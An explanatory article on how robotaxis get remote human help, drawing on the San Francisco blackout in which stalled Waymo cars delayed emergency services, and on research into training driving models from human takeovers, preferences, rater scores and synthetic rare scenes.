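KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), both reported this number as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That can't be right, because only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours, with an average of about two long stops per car.

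The city's evidence shows worse consequences than Waymo's does. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

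Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told a conference with the state commission on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in "a small number of instances". Even three such instances matter, because a 40-minute delay to an ambulance could lead to a death.

Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent, and its other figures don't fully account for the backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have finished the 58 hours of work in under an hour. So the answers probably took much longer than 30 seconds, or cars sent several requests per junction, or only some of the agents could take this type of question. Fewer than 70 agents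 may also have been on duty in December.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and cuts their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also sets off an internal alert. In December, 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension, and Waymo might have acted sooner if it had had this alert.

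At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had added, KQED reported. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said at the hearing that the agents' location had made no difference. Starting in July 2026, a state law requires that first responders be able to reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

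A blackout marker covers only blackouts, but Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would probably combine traffic lights without power with rubble, closed streets and a damaged phone network, so cars would need advice in more situations and have a worse connection for requesting it.

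### When to send a question, and how to word it

A rule for when to ask has to weigh the value of the advice against the cost of waiting for it. Let q be the chance that the car's own choice is wrong and h the chance that it is wrong after advice. Let C be the cost of a wrong choice, w the expected wait in seconds, and c the cost of each second the car stands there. A request is worth sending when

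(q − h) × C > c × w

If advice removes a 1% chance of an error as bad as blocking the junction for an hour, it is worth waiting up to 36 seconds for. The wait is normally a few seconds, so even a small doubt justifies asking. On 20 December, some cars waited minutes. Waiting was also more harmful than usual, because a car stopped in a jammed junction may be holding up a fire engine.

It would therefore make sense to raise the threshold for asking as the queue grows. A car slightly unsure about a dark signal would then treat it as a four-way stop, leaving the agents free to help cars with serious problems. A higher threshold would also help because each question lengthens the wait for every car behind it in the queue, and the inequality for a single car doesn't include that added wait.

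The wording of the request affects how quickly agents respond and how often they make mistakes. Motional's cars send the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Approval takes one click, and the car has already checked that the plan is drivable. But an agent who is given a ready-made plan while other cars are waiting may approve it too easily. The companies have not published figures on how often this happens.

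The car can also request either a fact or a decision from the agent. If it asks "Is this person a police officer?", it can apply the traffic rule itself once the agent answers. "Should the car go?" requires the agent to judge both the scene and the rule. Where the rule is clear, the factual question seems better because it depends less on the agent's knowledge of local law. This is relevant to one of Markey's complaints, that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence, although Waymo says it trains them on US road rules.

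### When no answer comes

The letters discuss lost connections more than any other topic. Interiano wrote that a truck must remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, if for any reason no specialist responds. Motional and Nuro said their cars come to a safe stop if the connection fails, and Waymo said its cars can drive on to a suitable place to pull over.

In San Francisco, the problem was that answers came late. Waymo attributes this to the backlog and does not mention a lost connection. A car that would have pulled over if it had lost its connection could therefore sit at a junction, still connected, waiting for a reply. With a time limit of, say, 30 seconds, the car would stop waiting in both cases and either take its turn at the junction or get out of the way.

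In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry needs a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Such a standard would presumably rule out stopping in the middle of a junction. Smith would accept a car as level 4, meaning it needs no human driver as a fallback within its operating limits, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. He distinguishes this from a car that simply pauses.

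### Whether the car can detect bad advice

Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo has described a separate onboard system for this, which it calls a "hard backstop". The system checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It should work well against errors that the sensors can detect. For example, if an agent suggests a path based on an image several seconds old, and a cyclist has since ridden into that path, the car can detect the cyclist.

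Errors about meaning are much harder to catch. Suppose the car asks whether an officer is waving it through. The agent sees the officer beckon and answers yes, but by the time the answer arrives, the officer has raised a palm to stop traffic. If the road ahead is still clear, the path passes the physical check. The car asked because it couldn't interpret the gesture, so it has little to test the answer against. Markey's office cites a real error of this kind, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

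The car's own estimate can still help catch an agent's mistakes. If the software puts the probability that the officer is signalling "go" at 5% and the agent answers "go", the system could refer the question to a second agent. This would lengthen the wait, so it suits questions on which a mistake could injure someone. It fails when the software's estimate is near 50%, which is when the car most needs advice.

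### Whether the answers train the next version

Motional gave Markey the clearest statement on whether companies save agents' answers for training. It said that path plans that people have reviewed, combined with the car's own data, "can become high-confidence training data" and so reduce the need for help across the fleet. Aurora and Nuro said more generally that they review sessions to improve their products. Waymo said that it logs and audits every interaction and that improvements to its software have reduced requests per mile, but it did not connect the two in its letter.

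Motional also published a rare measure of its progress. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. If the number of other requests had stayed constant, requests about obstacles would have fallen by 99%. But Motional published no totals, so part of the change could come from growth in other requests. The company attributes the change to better lane-changing and avoidance, but does not say how much of that improvement came from training on agents' answers.

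These answers have an advantage over ordinary recordings because each comes with a scene that was difficult for the software. But when the software is confident and wrong, it sends no question, so the agents miss the error, as the log triggers do. An answer may also get the car moving without being the best way to drive. For example, an agent might send a car around a van through the widest gap, when a careful driver might have waited five seconds for the van to leave.

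## Training a driving model on human corrections

The simplest way to train a driving model is to have it copy people, which is called imitation learning. Engineers record good drivers and adjust the model until it chooses similar paths in the same scenes. This works well for ordinary driving, but it teaches the model little about recovering from its own mistakes, because good drivers rarely make them.

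### How small errors compound

If a model steers slightly too far to the right on a straight road, the car ends up close to the kerb and pointing towards it. Careful drivers seldom get into that position, so the recordings contain few examples of it. The model's next decision is therefore more likely to be wrong, and may take the car into a position that is even rarer in the recordings. This is called compounding error, a distribution shift that the model causes by its own driving.

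Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive. Let ε be the chance that the model decides differently from the expert, measured in scenes from the expert's own driving. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, then

extra cost of copying ≤ T²ε

The square arises because the model has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T decisions.

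A model that plans ten times a second makes T = 100 decisions in a ten-second drive. If ε = 0.001, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10 wrong decisions per drive. If mistakes did not compound, the expected number would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

Ten wrong decisions per drive is an upper limit. If the first mistake made every later decision wrong, the average would be about 4.9 per drive, with none in about 90% of drives and about 51 in each of the others. Real cars often drift back on their own, which lowers the average further. But Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the number of extra wrong decisions grows with the square of T, so a drive twice as long would have four times as many.

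Recording more good driving does not necessarily improve a driving model. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space, and trained a model on the laps. The model kept falling off, and extra laps brought no improvement because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to get back from the edge. In a second game, they trained a model on the play of a program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The model often got stuck against obstacles, where the program had never been.

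### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect the expert's answers in the scenes that the model itself reaches. They call it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first model on the recordings.
2. The model drives, mistakes included. In early rounds the expert may make some of the decisions, so that the car does not spend all its time in hopeless positions.
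3. For each scene the model reached, the expert records what they would have done there.
4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier examples and train a new model on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the model that performs best in validation.

In the kart game, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

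The corresponding limit for DAgger is

extra cost ≤ uTε + a constant

The most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost, if the expert drives from then on, is u. If the expert can correct the mistake immediately, u is about 1 and the main term is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the limit for copying.

That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The constant could be larger than 0.1, although more rounds shrink it. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, unlimited driving in each round, and a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which deep neural networks generally lack. Also, ε now covers the awkward scenes that resulted from the models' own driving. If even the best model makes mistakes ten times as often in those scenes, the main term rises to 1.

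The value of u is especially important for driving. It is small when a car drifts towards a lane marking, because the car can recover in a second or two. But once a car has pulled out in front of a truck, even an expert may be unable to recover. If one wrong decision can ruin the remaining hundred decisions, u is 100 and the limit returns to 10.

Step 3 is hard for people. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, sees how the car responds and adjusts. When the model has control, the expert's steering has no effect, so the expert may keep turning the wheel as the car drifts, and the recorded correction may be much too strong. Labelling still pictures afterwards removes the time pressure, but few people can name the right steering angle from a photograph. On a real road, the car would also have to act on the model's mistakes while the expert recorded corrections.

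Many researchers use a computer program as the expert instead of a person. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the expert is a rule-based program that gets the exact position of every road user from the simulator. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the model's. Such programs are convenient for comparing training methods, but they don't reproduce the fatigue and late reactions of human drivers.

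### What a takeover shows

People can give better corrections when they take the wheel. They feel the car respond, they can prevent an accident, and the recording starts from a situation that the model's driving led to.

The human's driving after the takeover shows one workable way to handle that situation, but it may not be the best way. For example, a driver who notices a stopped van late has to brake hard, and a model that copies the recording also learns to brake late and hard.

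The seconds before the takeover are harder to use. A takeover suggests that something was wrong, but the error may have come five seconds earlier, when the car failed to slow down. Those seconds also contain no example of what the car should have done instead. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing guidance as text. Its driving model writes itself a short instruction before choosing a path. For the second before each takeover, the researchers train the model to write a suitable warning, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The finished model kept a larger margin from other road users than the starting model, with an average time to collision 11.76% longer. The expert in this study was again a program.

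Because drivers sometimes fail to step in, a drive without takeovers is only weak evidence that the model drove acceptably. It also doesn't show that the chosen path was better than the alternatives.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used real takeovers from cars driving under human supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They kept 11,162 one-minute recordings, about 186 hours. Of the raw takeovers, 35.8% concerned navigation, such as a missed turn.

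They deal with late and needless takeovers in four steps:

1. For each moment, software collects alternative paths. Some are the driver's correction moved forward in time by between half a second and 2.5 seconds. Others are the model's own plans and random variations of them.
2. A second model, the scorer, learns to favour paths close to good driving. It also learns to mark down any recorded path that led to a takeover within six seconds. Uninterrupted automated driving counts as good, so silence is treated as approval.
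3. In the six seconds before a takeover, the software replaces the recorded path with the best alternative, but only if that scores clearly higher. This happened in about a third of cases.
4. Engineers train the driving model on the revised paths.

The collection includes the model's own plans because the driver may have intervened for no good reason. The scorer is necessary because a correction moved earlier in time can take the car off the road, for instance by turning before the corner.

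| Training after release | Scenes completed, out of 587 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 416 | 70.87% |
| Copying the recorded paths | 442 | 75.30% |
| Copying the revised paths | 479 | 81.60% |

Simple copying prevented 26 of the 171 failures, and revising the paths before training on them prevented 63. In scenes where another car cut in, simple copying did worse than no training by five scenes out of 245. That fits the concern that the model would learn to react late, though the difference is small.

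The timing of the corrections seems to matter. The success rate was 75.93% when the software could shift them by up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.48% when it could shift them by up to 2.5 seconds. But Ren and colleagues compared these settings on the same scenes that produced the headline result of 81.60%, so that figure may be a little high.

The tests took place in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Ren and colleagues call them closed-loop because the car moves according to its own plans. However, the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements and does not react to the car, so the tests are not closed-loop in the stricter sense. The listed checks cover collisions and invalid outputs, so a car that broke a traffic rule without hitting anything could apparently still pass.

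### Learning from a pair of paths

A takeover also provides two paths for the same scene, the one the person drove and the one the model had planned. Preference learning trains the model on a comparison of the two. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models.

Let x be the scene, y⁺ the person's path and y⁻ the model's. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to path y, and π₀(y | x) the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

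L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the person's path has gained probability, relative to its starting value, compared with the model's path. The constant β controls how quickly the loss levels off. With a small β the training keeps pushing for longer, so the model can move further from the frozen copy.

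For example, an officer waves a car through a red light. The model initially gives a probability of 0.1 to going and 0.6 to waiting, and the person in the car takes over and goes. Before training, the ratio of current to initial probability is 1 for both actions, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training changes both probabilities to 0.3. The probability of going has tripled and the probability of waiting has halved, so the ratio for going is six times the ratio for waiting. With β = 1, σ is 6/7 and the loss drops to 0.15.

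However, the loss would be the same if both probabilities had fallen to 0.05. The first would have halved and the second would have fallen to a twelfth of what it was, so their ratio would again have changed by a factor of six. The model would now be less likely to follow the person than before, and 90% of the probability would be on paths that nobody had compared.

This is a good reason to combine preferences with copying. Liu and colleagues first train their model to copy the takeovers and then train it on the pairs, repeating both stages over several rounds. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses both at once. With a program standing in for the human driver, its full method succeeded on 81% of test drives, compared with 42% for copying alone and 4% for preferences alone. The method normally uses a simpler loss than DPO, without the frozen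 copy, but DPO did about as well, at 80%.

### Applying one correction to the next few moments

Cai and colleagues also wanted to reduce the work for the supervisor, who normally has to watch constantly and guess what the car will do next. Their screen shows the car's predicted path over the next second if it continues as it is. If that path ends in a crash, the supervisor takes over with a game controller before the car gets there.

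When a person intervenes early, the car never enters the dangerous scene, so the model gets no examples from it. The software therefore adds a preference pair for each of the next few predicted positions, on the assumption that the person would prefer the same correction there. If the person steers left to avoid a parked car, the model also learns to prefer steering left from a position slightly closer to it.

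The assumption is less likely to hold further ahead, since the right action half a second later may be to straighten up. Looking further ahead covers more of the scenes the model would reach but makes the pairs less accurate. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on the model's shortfall that includes both effects. In their driving tests, looking four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

Five university students, all with driving licences and experience of video games, took part. They trained models in MetaDrive, a driving simulator:

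| Training method | Steps with a person in control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded drives | 20,000 | 0% |
| PVP, the best earlier method in the comparison | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| The people themselves | n/a | 95% |

Copying did worst even though it used nearly seven times as much human driving as the new method, which is roughly what we would expect from compounding error. A complete training session took 12 minutes.

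The task was much easier than real driving. The model received 259 numbers describing its situation and did not have to interpret camera images. Cai and colleagues also assume that the person always knows the right action and carries it out accurately. They have not tried the method on a physical vehicle. They propose a simpler prediction for real roads that treats all other traffic as stationary. It did nearly as well in the simulator, but a one-second forecast on a freeway could be badly wrong if the car ahead brakes.

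### What happens when the examples are all near-crashes

In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to a much larger model, which takes in camera images and reasons in words. They first trained it on questions and answers about driving, then let it drive in a simulator. When it crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scene, and a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset took over when the situation became dangerous. Each takeover became a DPO pair. They do not report how many drivers took part.

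Training on the takeovers raised the model's driving score from 53.26 to 72.18 on Bench2Drive, a set of difficult routes in the CARLA simulator. The score combines how much of a route the car completes with how many infractions it commits. The training also raised the share of routes completed successfully from 20% to 50%.

These results come from Dev10, a subset of Bench2Drive. The name and the round percentages suggest ten routes, in which case the success rate rose from two routes to five. That is encouraging, but a few lucky routes could account for much of the gain. Fang and colleagues also report a lead of 7.96 points over the best rival, but that rival's score does not come from Dev10, so the two are not directly comparable. The score is also no longer among the highest. Gao and colleagues reached 89.72 in 2026 on the full benchmark of 220 routes.

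The side effects, which Fang and colleagues describe on the project's web page, are perhaps the most useful result. The model braked hard at the slightest sign that a neighbouring car might enter its lane, which they liken to "PTSD". It also failed completely at giving way, and in one test it did not yield to an emergency vehicle behind it. They suspect the training contained too many dangerous scenes.

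That explanation makes sense, because the pairs came from scenes in which the model had crashed or got stuck and the driver then stepped in to avoid danger. The cautious path was presumably better in most of these scenes. Few pairs showed a driver pressing on past a harmless car or moving aside to let somebody through. A developer could also ask drivers to take over when the model brakes needlessly or drives discourteously. Mixing in ordinary driving should help too. Gao and colleagues draw only a fifth of their training samples from takeovers and the second before each one, and take the rest from the original data.

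### How much correction is enough

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, studied online behaviour cloning, in which a model copies people's corrections while it continues to be used. People watched a driving model in CARLA and corrected it through the keyboard. A small extra network learned to imitate them and to estimate P, the probability that a person would take over. The car then blends two actions:

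action = P × (imitated human action) + (1 − P) × (original model's action)

The main baseline was LMDrive, a driving model that follows spoken-style instructions. With the extra network, its driving score rose from 26.955 to 35.613 on long routes, from 50.410 to 64.036 on short ones and from 52.084 to 72.589 on the shortest. On long routes the car got further, but its score for traffic violations fell from 0.724 to 0.650, where 1 is perfect. This may be partly because a car that drives further has more opportunities to break a rule.

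Shi and colleagues then limited the number of frames in which people could intervene:

| Maximum frames of intervention | Long routes | Short routes | Shortest routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.955 | 50.410 | 52.084 |
| 1,500 | 26.452 | 48.568 | 60.142 |
| 3,000 | 30.683 | 53.885 | 69.258 |
| 4,500 | 33.925 | 55.792 | 70.194 |
| No limit | 35.613 | 64.036 | 72.589 |

On the long and short routes, the model did slightly worse with a limit of 1,500 frames than with no human help. Shi and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples to predict when a person would take over, so it interfered at the wrong times. Interventions usually lasted 2,000 to 3,000 frames, so the limit probably cut many of them short.

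The finding that a little correction may do harm is plausible but weakly supported. The losses are 0.5 and 1.8 points, from three evaluation runs with no measure of how much the runs varied, and on the shortest routes the same limit brought a gain of 8 points. The score fell much further when Shi and colleagues trained the network once on a fixed set of data, without adding new corrections in rounds as DAgger does. On long routes it dropped to 12.663, less than half of what LMDrive scored without any help.

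Shi and colleagues don't report how many people took part, but they found a difference of only 1 to 2 points between experienced and inexperienced drivers. They attribute this to the task being simple, since most people can see when a simulated car turns the wrong way. The result probably wouldn't hold at a real junction with an officer and a fire engine. The CARLA simulator also left out sensor noise, communication delays and much of the unpredictability of real road users.

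Blending could also cause a collision. If the imitated driver would pass an obstacle on the left and the original model would pass it on the right, averaging the two steering commands could send the car straight into it. Choosing one of the two actions avoids this but makes changes more abrupt.

### Which kind of feedback to ask for

People can also give feedback without driving, by labelling a scene, ranking several paths or rating each one. The cost comparisons below are approximate, since none of these studies measured the costs side by side.

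| Feedback | Cost in people's time | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "officer waving traffic on" | Seconds per scene | What is there, or which action is right | How to carry out the action |
| Demonstration | As long as the drive itself | A complete, drivable path | How to recover from the model's mistakes |
| Takeover | The whole supervised drive, mostly spent watching | A way out of a scene the model led to | When the error began, and whether silence meant approval |
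| Ranking of several paths | Perhaps a minute or two per scene | Which path is better | Whether the best one is good enough |
| Rating of several paths | Several minutes per scene | How good each path is | What happens after the car follows it |

Choosing the better of two paths gives at most 1 bit of information. Ranking three gives at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, because there are six possible orders. Scoring three paths from 0 to 10 gives at most 3 × log₂ 11 ≈ 10.4 bits, though the real amount is lower because raters use some scores much more than others. A recorded path contains many more numbers, but each position is largely predictable from the one before, and the recording doesn't show whether a different path would have been just as good.

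The situation that feedback covers may matter more than how many bits the feedback contains. A model learns almost nothing new from an hour of demonstrations on an empty road, while a single label can be valuable if it settles what a hand signal meant. For the officer at the red light, a label is probably the best feedback to collect first, because the car can already drive across a junction and only has to learn that it should. For squeezing past a badly parked truck, the hard part is choosing the path, so a demonstration or a set of ratings is more useful.

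### Rating paths in rare scenes

Waymo's dataset of difficult driving, *WOD-E2E*, shows how ratings work in practice. It consists of 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, in categories such as construction, cyclists and debris on the road. The rating process goes as follows:

1. A rater watches the whole recording and picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the problem is visible and the car has begun to respond.
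2. A model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software reduces them to a varied selection, usually fewer than 12.
3. The rater chooses three of them, including at least one good one.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. If a path has several faults at once, the rater may take off more.

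The best path in each scene must score at least 6, which Waymo treats as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. The standard deductions don't fit this threshold very well. With those deductions alone, a path that is unsafe but has no other fault would still score 8, and one that failed all five criteria would score 2. Raters therefore have to rely largely on extra deductions to separate a near miss from a serious crash.

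The ratings also make it possible to score paths that no rater has seen. The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's path with the three rated ones, three and five seconds ahead. Around each rated path it allows a tolerance in the direction of travel (τ_long) and to the side (τ_side). If the model's path is off by d_long and d_side, it earns

rater's score × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m is the larger of d_long/τ_long and d_side/τ_side

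The model gets the rater's full score within the tolerance, but the score drops quickly outside it. The calculation takes the best result among the three rated paths, averages the scores at the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. Suppose a model is within the tolerance of a path rated 9 after three seconds but 2.7 metres to the side of it after five. The first score is 9. Because 2.7 metres is 1.5 times the tolerance, m is 1.5 and the second score is 9 × 0.1^0.5 = 2.8. The model's final score is the average of the two, 5.9, unless one of the other rated paths gives a better match.

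Rater scores are fairer than measuring the distance from the recorded driver's path, because a model can get full marks for any path that a rater considered good. Across 19 models submitted to Waymo, the two measures agreed only loosely. WayNet's distance errors were among the smallest, but its rater score was much lower than most.

However, the tolerances are generous for some purposes. A car that should stay still can move 2 metres in the direction of travel after three seconds and 3.6 metres after five, so a model that crept 3 metres into a crosswalk would still get the full score for waiting. The minimum score of 4 is similarly generous at the bottom of the scale, since a path that matches one rated 2 scores the same as a path that matches one rated 4.

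Developers can use the rater score for training as well as testing. Poutine, a model trained with this score as its reward, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Waymo attributes most of the difference in their gains from this training to the choice of reward, although the two models also learned from different datasets. Poutine's developers trained and tested it on the same kind of score, so some of its advantage could come from fitting the score's tolerances rather than from driving better.

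The other road users in the recording do not react to the path being judged, just as in silent comparison with a driver. Waymo did not simulate the outcome because realistic sensor simulation required too much computing power, so each test ends with a single five-second plan. A model can score well on thousands of these plans and still make compounding errors on the road, because it never has to continue from where its own plan led during the test.

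## Retraining on rare cases and testing the new version

Suppose a company's reviewers find 200 clips of an officer waving traffic through a red light, label each one "go", and add them to a training set of a million clips. During retraining, software draws random groups of clips, called batches, and adjusts the model slightly after each one. With 512 clips to a batch, only about one batch in ten would include any of the 200, so adding them would change the model little.

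### Raising the share of rare cases

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which means drawing each rare clip w times as often as an ordinary one. If n of the N clips are rare, their share of the training becomes

share = wn / (wn + N − n)

| Weight w | Share of training | Officer clips per batch of 512 | Appearances of each officer clip per million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.1 | 1 |
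| 10 | 0.2% | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2% | 10 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 16.7% | 85 | 833 |

Engineers can also keep the sampling unchanged and multiply the training loss on each officer clip by w. This moves the model in the same direction on average, but the officer clips contribute through occasional large updates.

One danger of high weights is that a model trained 833 times on each of the same 200 clips (last column) may memorise the shopfronts behind the officers instead of learning the gesture.

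High weights can also make the car overreact, because the model learns that officers are more common than they are. In a model that estimates probabilities well, a weight of w multiplies the odds of the rare class by w. If a distant figure in a reflective vest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an officer directing traffic, a model trained with w = 1,000 puts that chance at about 50%. Engineers can correct the estimate by dividing the odds by w, but not if the driving model outputs only a path and no probabilities.

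*OnCue* (2026) used simulated scenes where a hazard appears from behind an obstruction to measure the benefit and side effects of retraining. A model trained only on ordinary logs hit the hazard in 78.4% of 484 tests. Adding the generated scenes to its training cut this to 23.7%, but the model also hesitated more in ordinary driving. Choosing different demonstrations reduced the hesitation and lost only 3.2 points of the improvement, which seems worthwhile. The safe-response rate rose from 6.5% to only 37.8%, so the model apparently still didn't drive well in many of the tests where it avoided a collision.

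*RiskStage* (2026) found no such drawback when it retrained three driving models on increasing shares of dangerous scenes. At the highest share, collision rates fell by 9% to 12%, and they also fell on the original, ordinary scenes. But that mixture still included some ordinary scenes, and collision rates don't measure unnecessary braking.

Companies also use heavy oversampling. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a training set with about 504 million frames tagged as interactions and 712 million ordinary ones. The tagged frames make up 41% of the two groups combined, and the developers sample them even more often than that.

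### Keeping what the model already knows

Retraining a self-driving car on scenes with police officers can make it worse at merging, because both skills use the same network weights. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) presents a benchmark for forgetting in driving models built on vision-language models. It argues that retraining such models on a narrow task always causes some catastrophic forgetting.

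The usual defence is replay, which mixes earlier training data into the new batches. A small amount can be enough. In a language model experiment in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), old examples made up 6.25% of each batch. This reduced the extra accuracy lost in later training from 13.1 points to 1.1, and from 36.1 points to 3.8 in a harsher test.

Driving developers often keep far more of the old data, as Gao and colleagues did. The language-model result suggests that they may not need so much to prevent forgetting. But in driving, the ordinary clips also limit overreaction, because they show many people in reflective vests who are not directing traffic.

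Another defence is to penalise changes to the weights that earlier skills depend on most. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that this preserved general driving well but left more hard cases unsolved than any other method in the comparison. The paper's own method adds small trainable modules to the planner. This resulted in 41% fewer forgotten cases than retraining the whole planner by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for its actions.

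### Building variations of a logged case

Simulation can add variety that oversampling can't. *M4World* (2026) gives the example of a detector that often missed a truck hauling trees. The developers adapted a video simulator using a few real clips of the truck, then used it to generate more clips. A detector trained on the synthetic clips found the truck more often and did about as well as before on ordinary objects.

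When engineers change a recorded scene, they may also need to change the path used as the training label. If they insert a car that cuts in, the human driver's original path may now lead to a collision. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared training on scenes aimed at each model's own weaknesses with training on generic dangerous scenes that kept the original driver's path as the label. The generic scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 19.1% but raised DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 38.8%. The targeted scenes cut the rates to 12.2% and 19.2%, respectively. Both the targeting and the labels differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

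People still design much of the simulated scene when it involves hand signals. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes instructions from traffic police among more than 50 types of scenario. Its developers designed one to eight road users by hand for each type, then placed them in several recorded locations, giving over 230 scenarios. People also have to check what a generator produces. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that unfiltered synthetic data can introduce visual artefacts or bias the planner, and that a generator steered towards dangerous scenarios may keep producing the same few cases.

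### World Engine

*World Engine* (2026) automates most of the path from a logged failure to a retrained model:

1. A base driving model plans a path for each logged scene. Software flags the scene if the path hits something or leaves the road.
2. The software rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from the camera and laser recordings. It keeps vehicles and pedestrians separate from the background, so it can move them and render the view from a new position.
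3. A second model generates the surrounding traffic, which reacts to the car. It can make a neighbouring vehicle cut in, for example, and turn one scene into hundreds.
4. The driving model practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning. It earns rewards for safety, progress and comfort, and pays a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour, which limits forgetting.

The first step flagged 5,340 scenes in the public nuPlan dataset, about a tenth of those searched, so it defined the long tail broadly. The researchers then tested the model on 288 other failure-prone scenes. To pass, the car had to drive for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

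| Training added to the base model | Scenes passed | Progress score | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Ordinary logs | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Rare logs | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Practice in rebuilt rare scenes, without generated traffic | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full World Engine | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

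The rise from 73.66% to 88.89% cut failures from about 76 to 32. Training on the rare logs alone brought no gain in scenes passed, which fits the earlier finding that models learn little from recordings about recovering from their own mistakes. The synthetic replays brought nearly the full gain, but progress dropped by almost a third. A car can get through a four-second scene by braking, so the pass rate alone would not have shown that it was driving too cautiously.

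The researchers estimate that matching the full gain by adding ordinary data would take roughly ten times as much data, though this extrapolates beyond their data. They also tested the model in the same simulator they used to train it, so some of the improvement could come from adapting to that simulator.

The production trial at Huawei partly addresses that concern because it used the company's own test system and the car's computer. Engineers trained a base model on 80,000 hours of driving, then retrained it on 1 million generated clips mixed with 5 million ordinary ones. Generated clips therefore made up one-sixth of the retraining mix, the same share as in the last row of the oversampling table.

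| Simulated test | Cases | Change in collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles cutting in | 643 | −45.5% |
| Other rare interactions | 1,206 | −15.8% with pedestrians and cyclists, −24.1% at intersections |
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | −13.2% with moving objects, −20.0% with stationary ones |

The improvement in ordinary driving is good evidence against serious forgetting. The main result, a 45.5% drop in collisions, is harder to judge because the results give percentages without collision counts. Collisions could have fallen from 11 to 6 or from 110 to 60.

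On about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, the base model needed one safety intervention and the retrained model needed none. If the two were equally safe, there would still be a 50% chance that a single intervention happened with the base model, so this result is almost no evidence about which is better.

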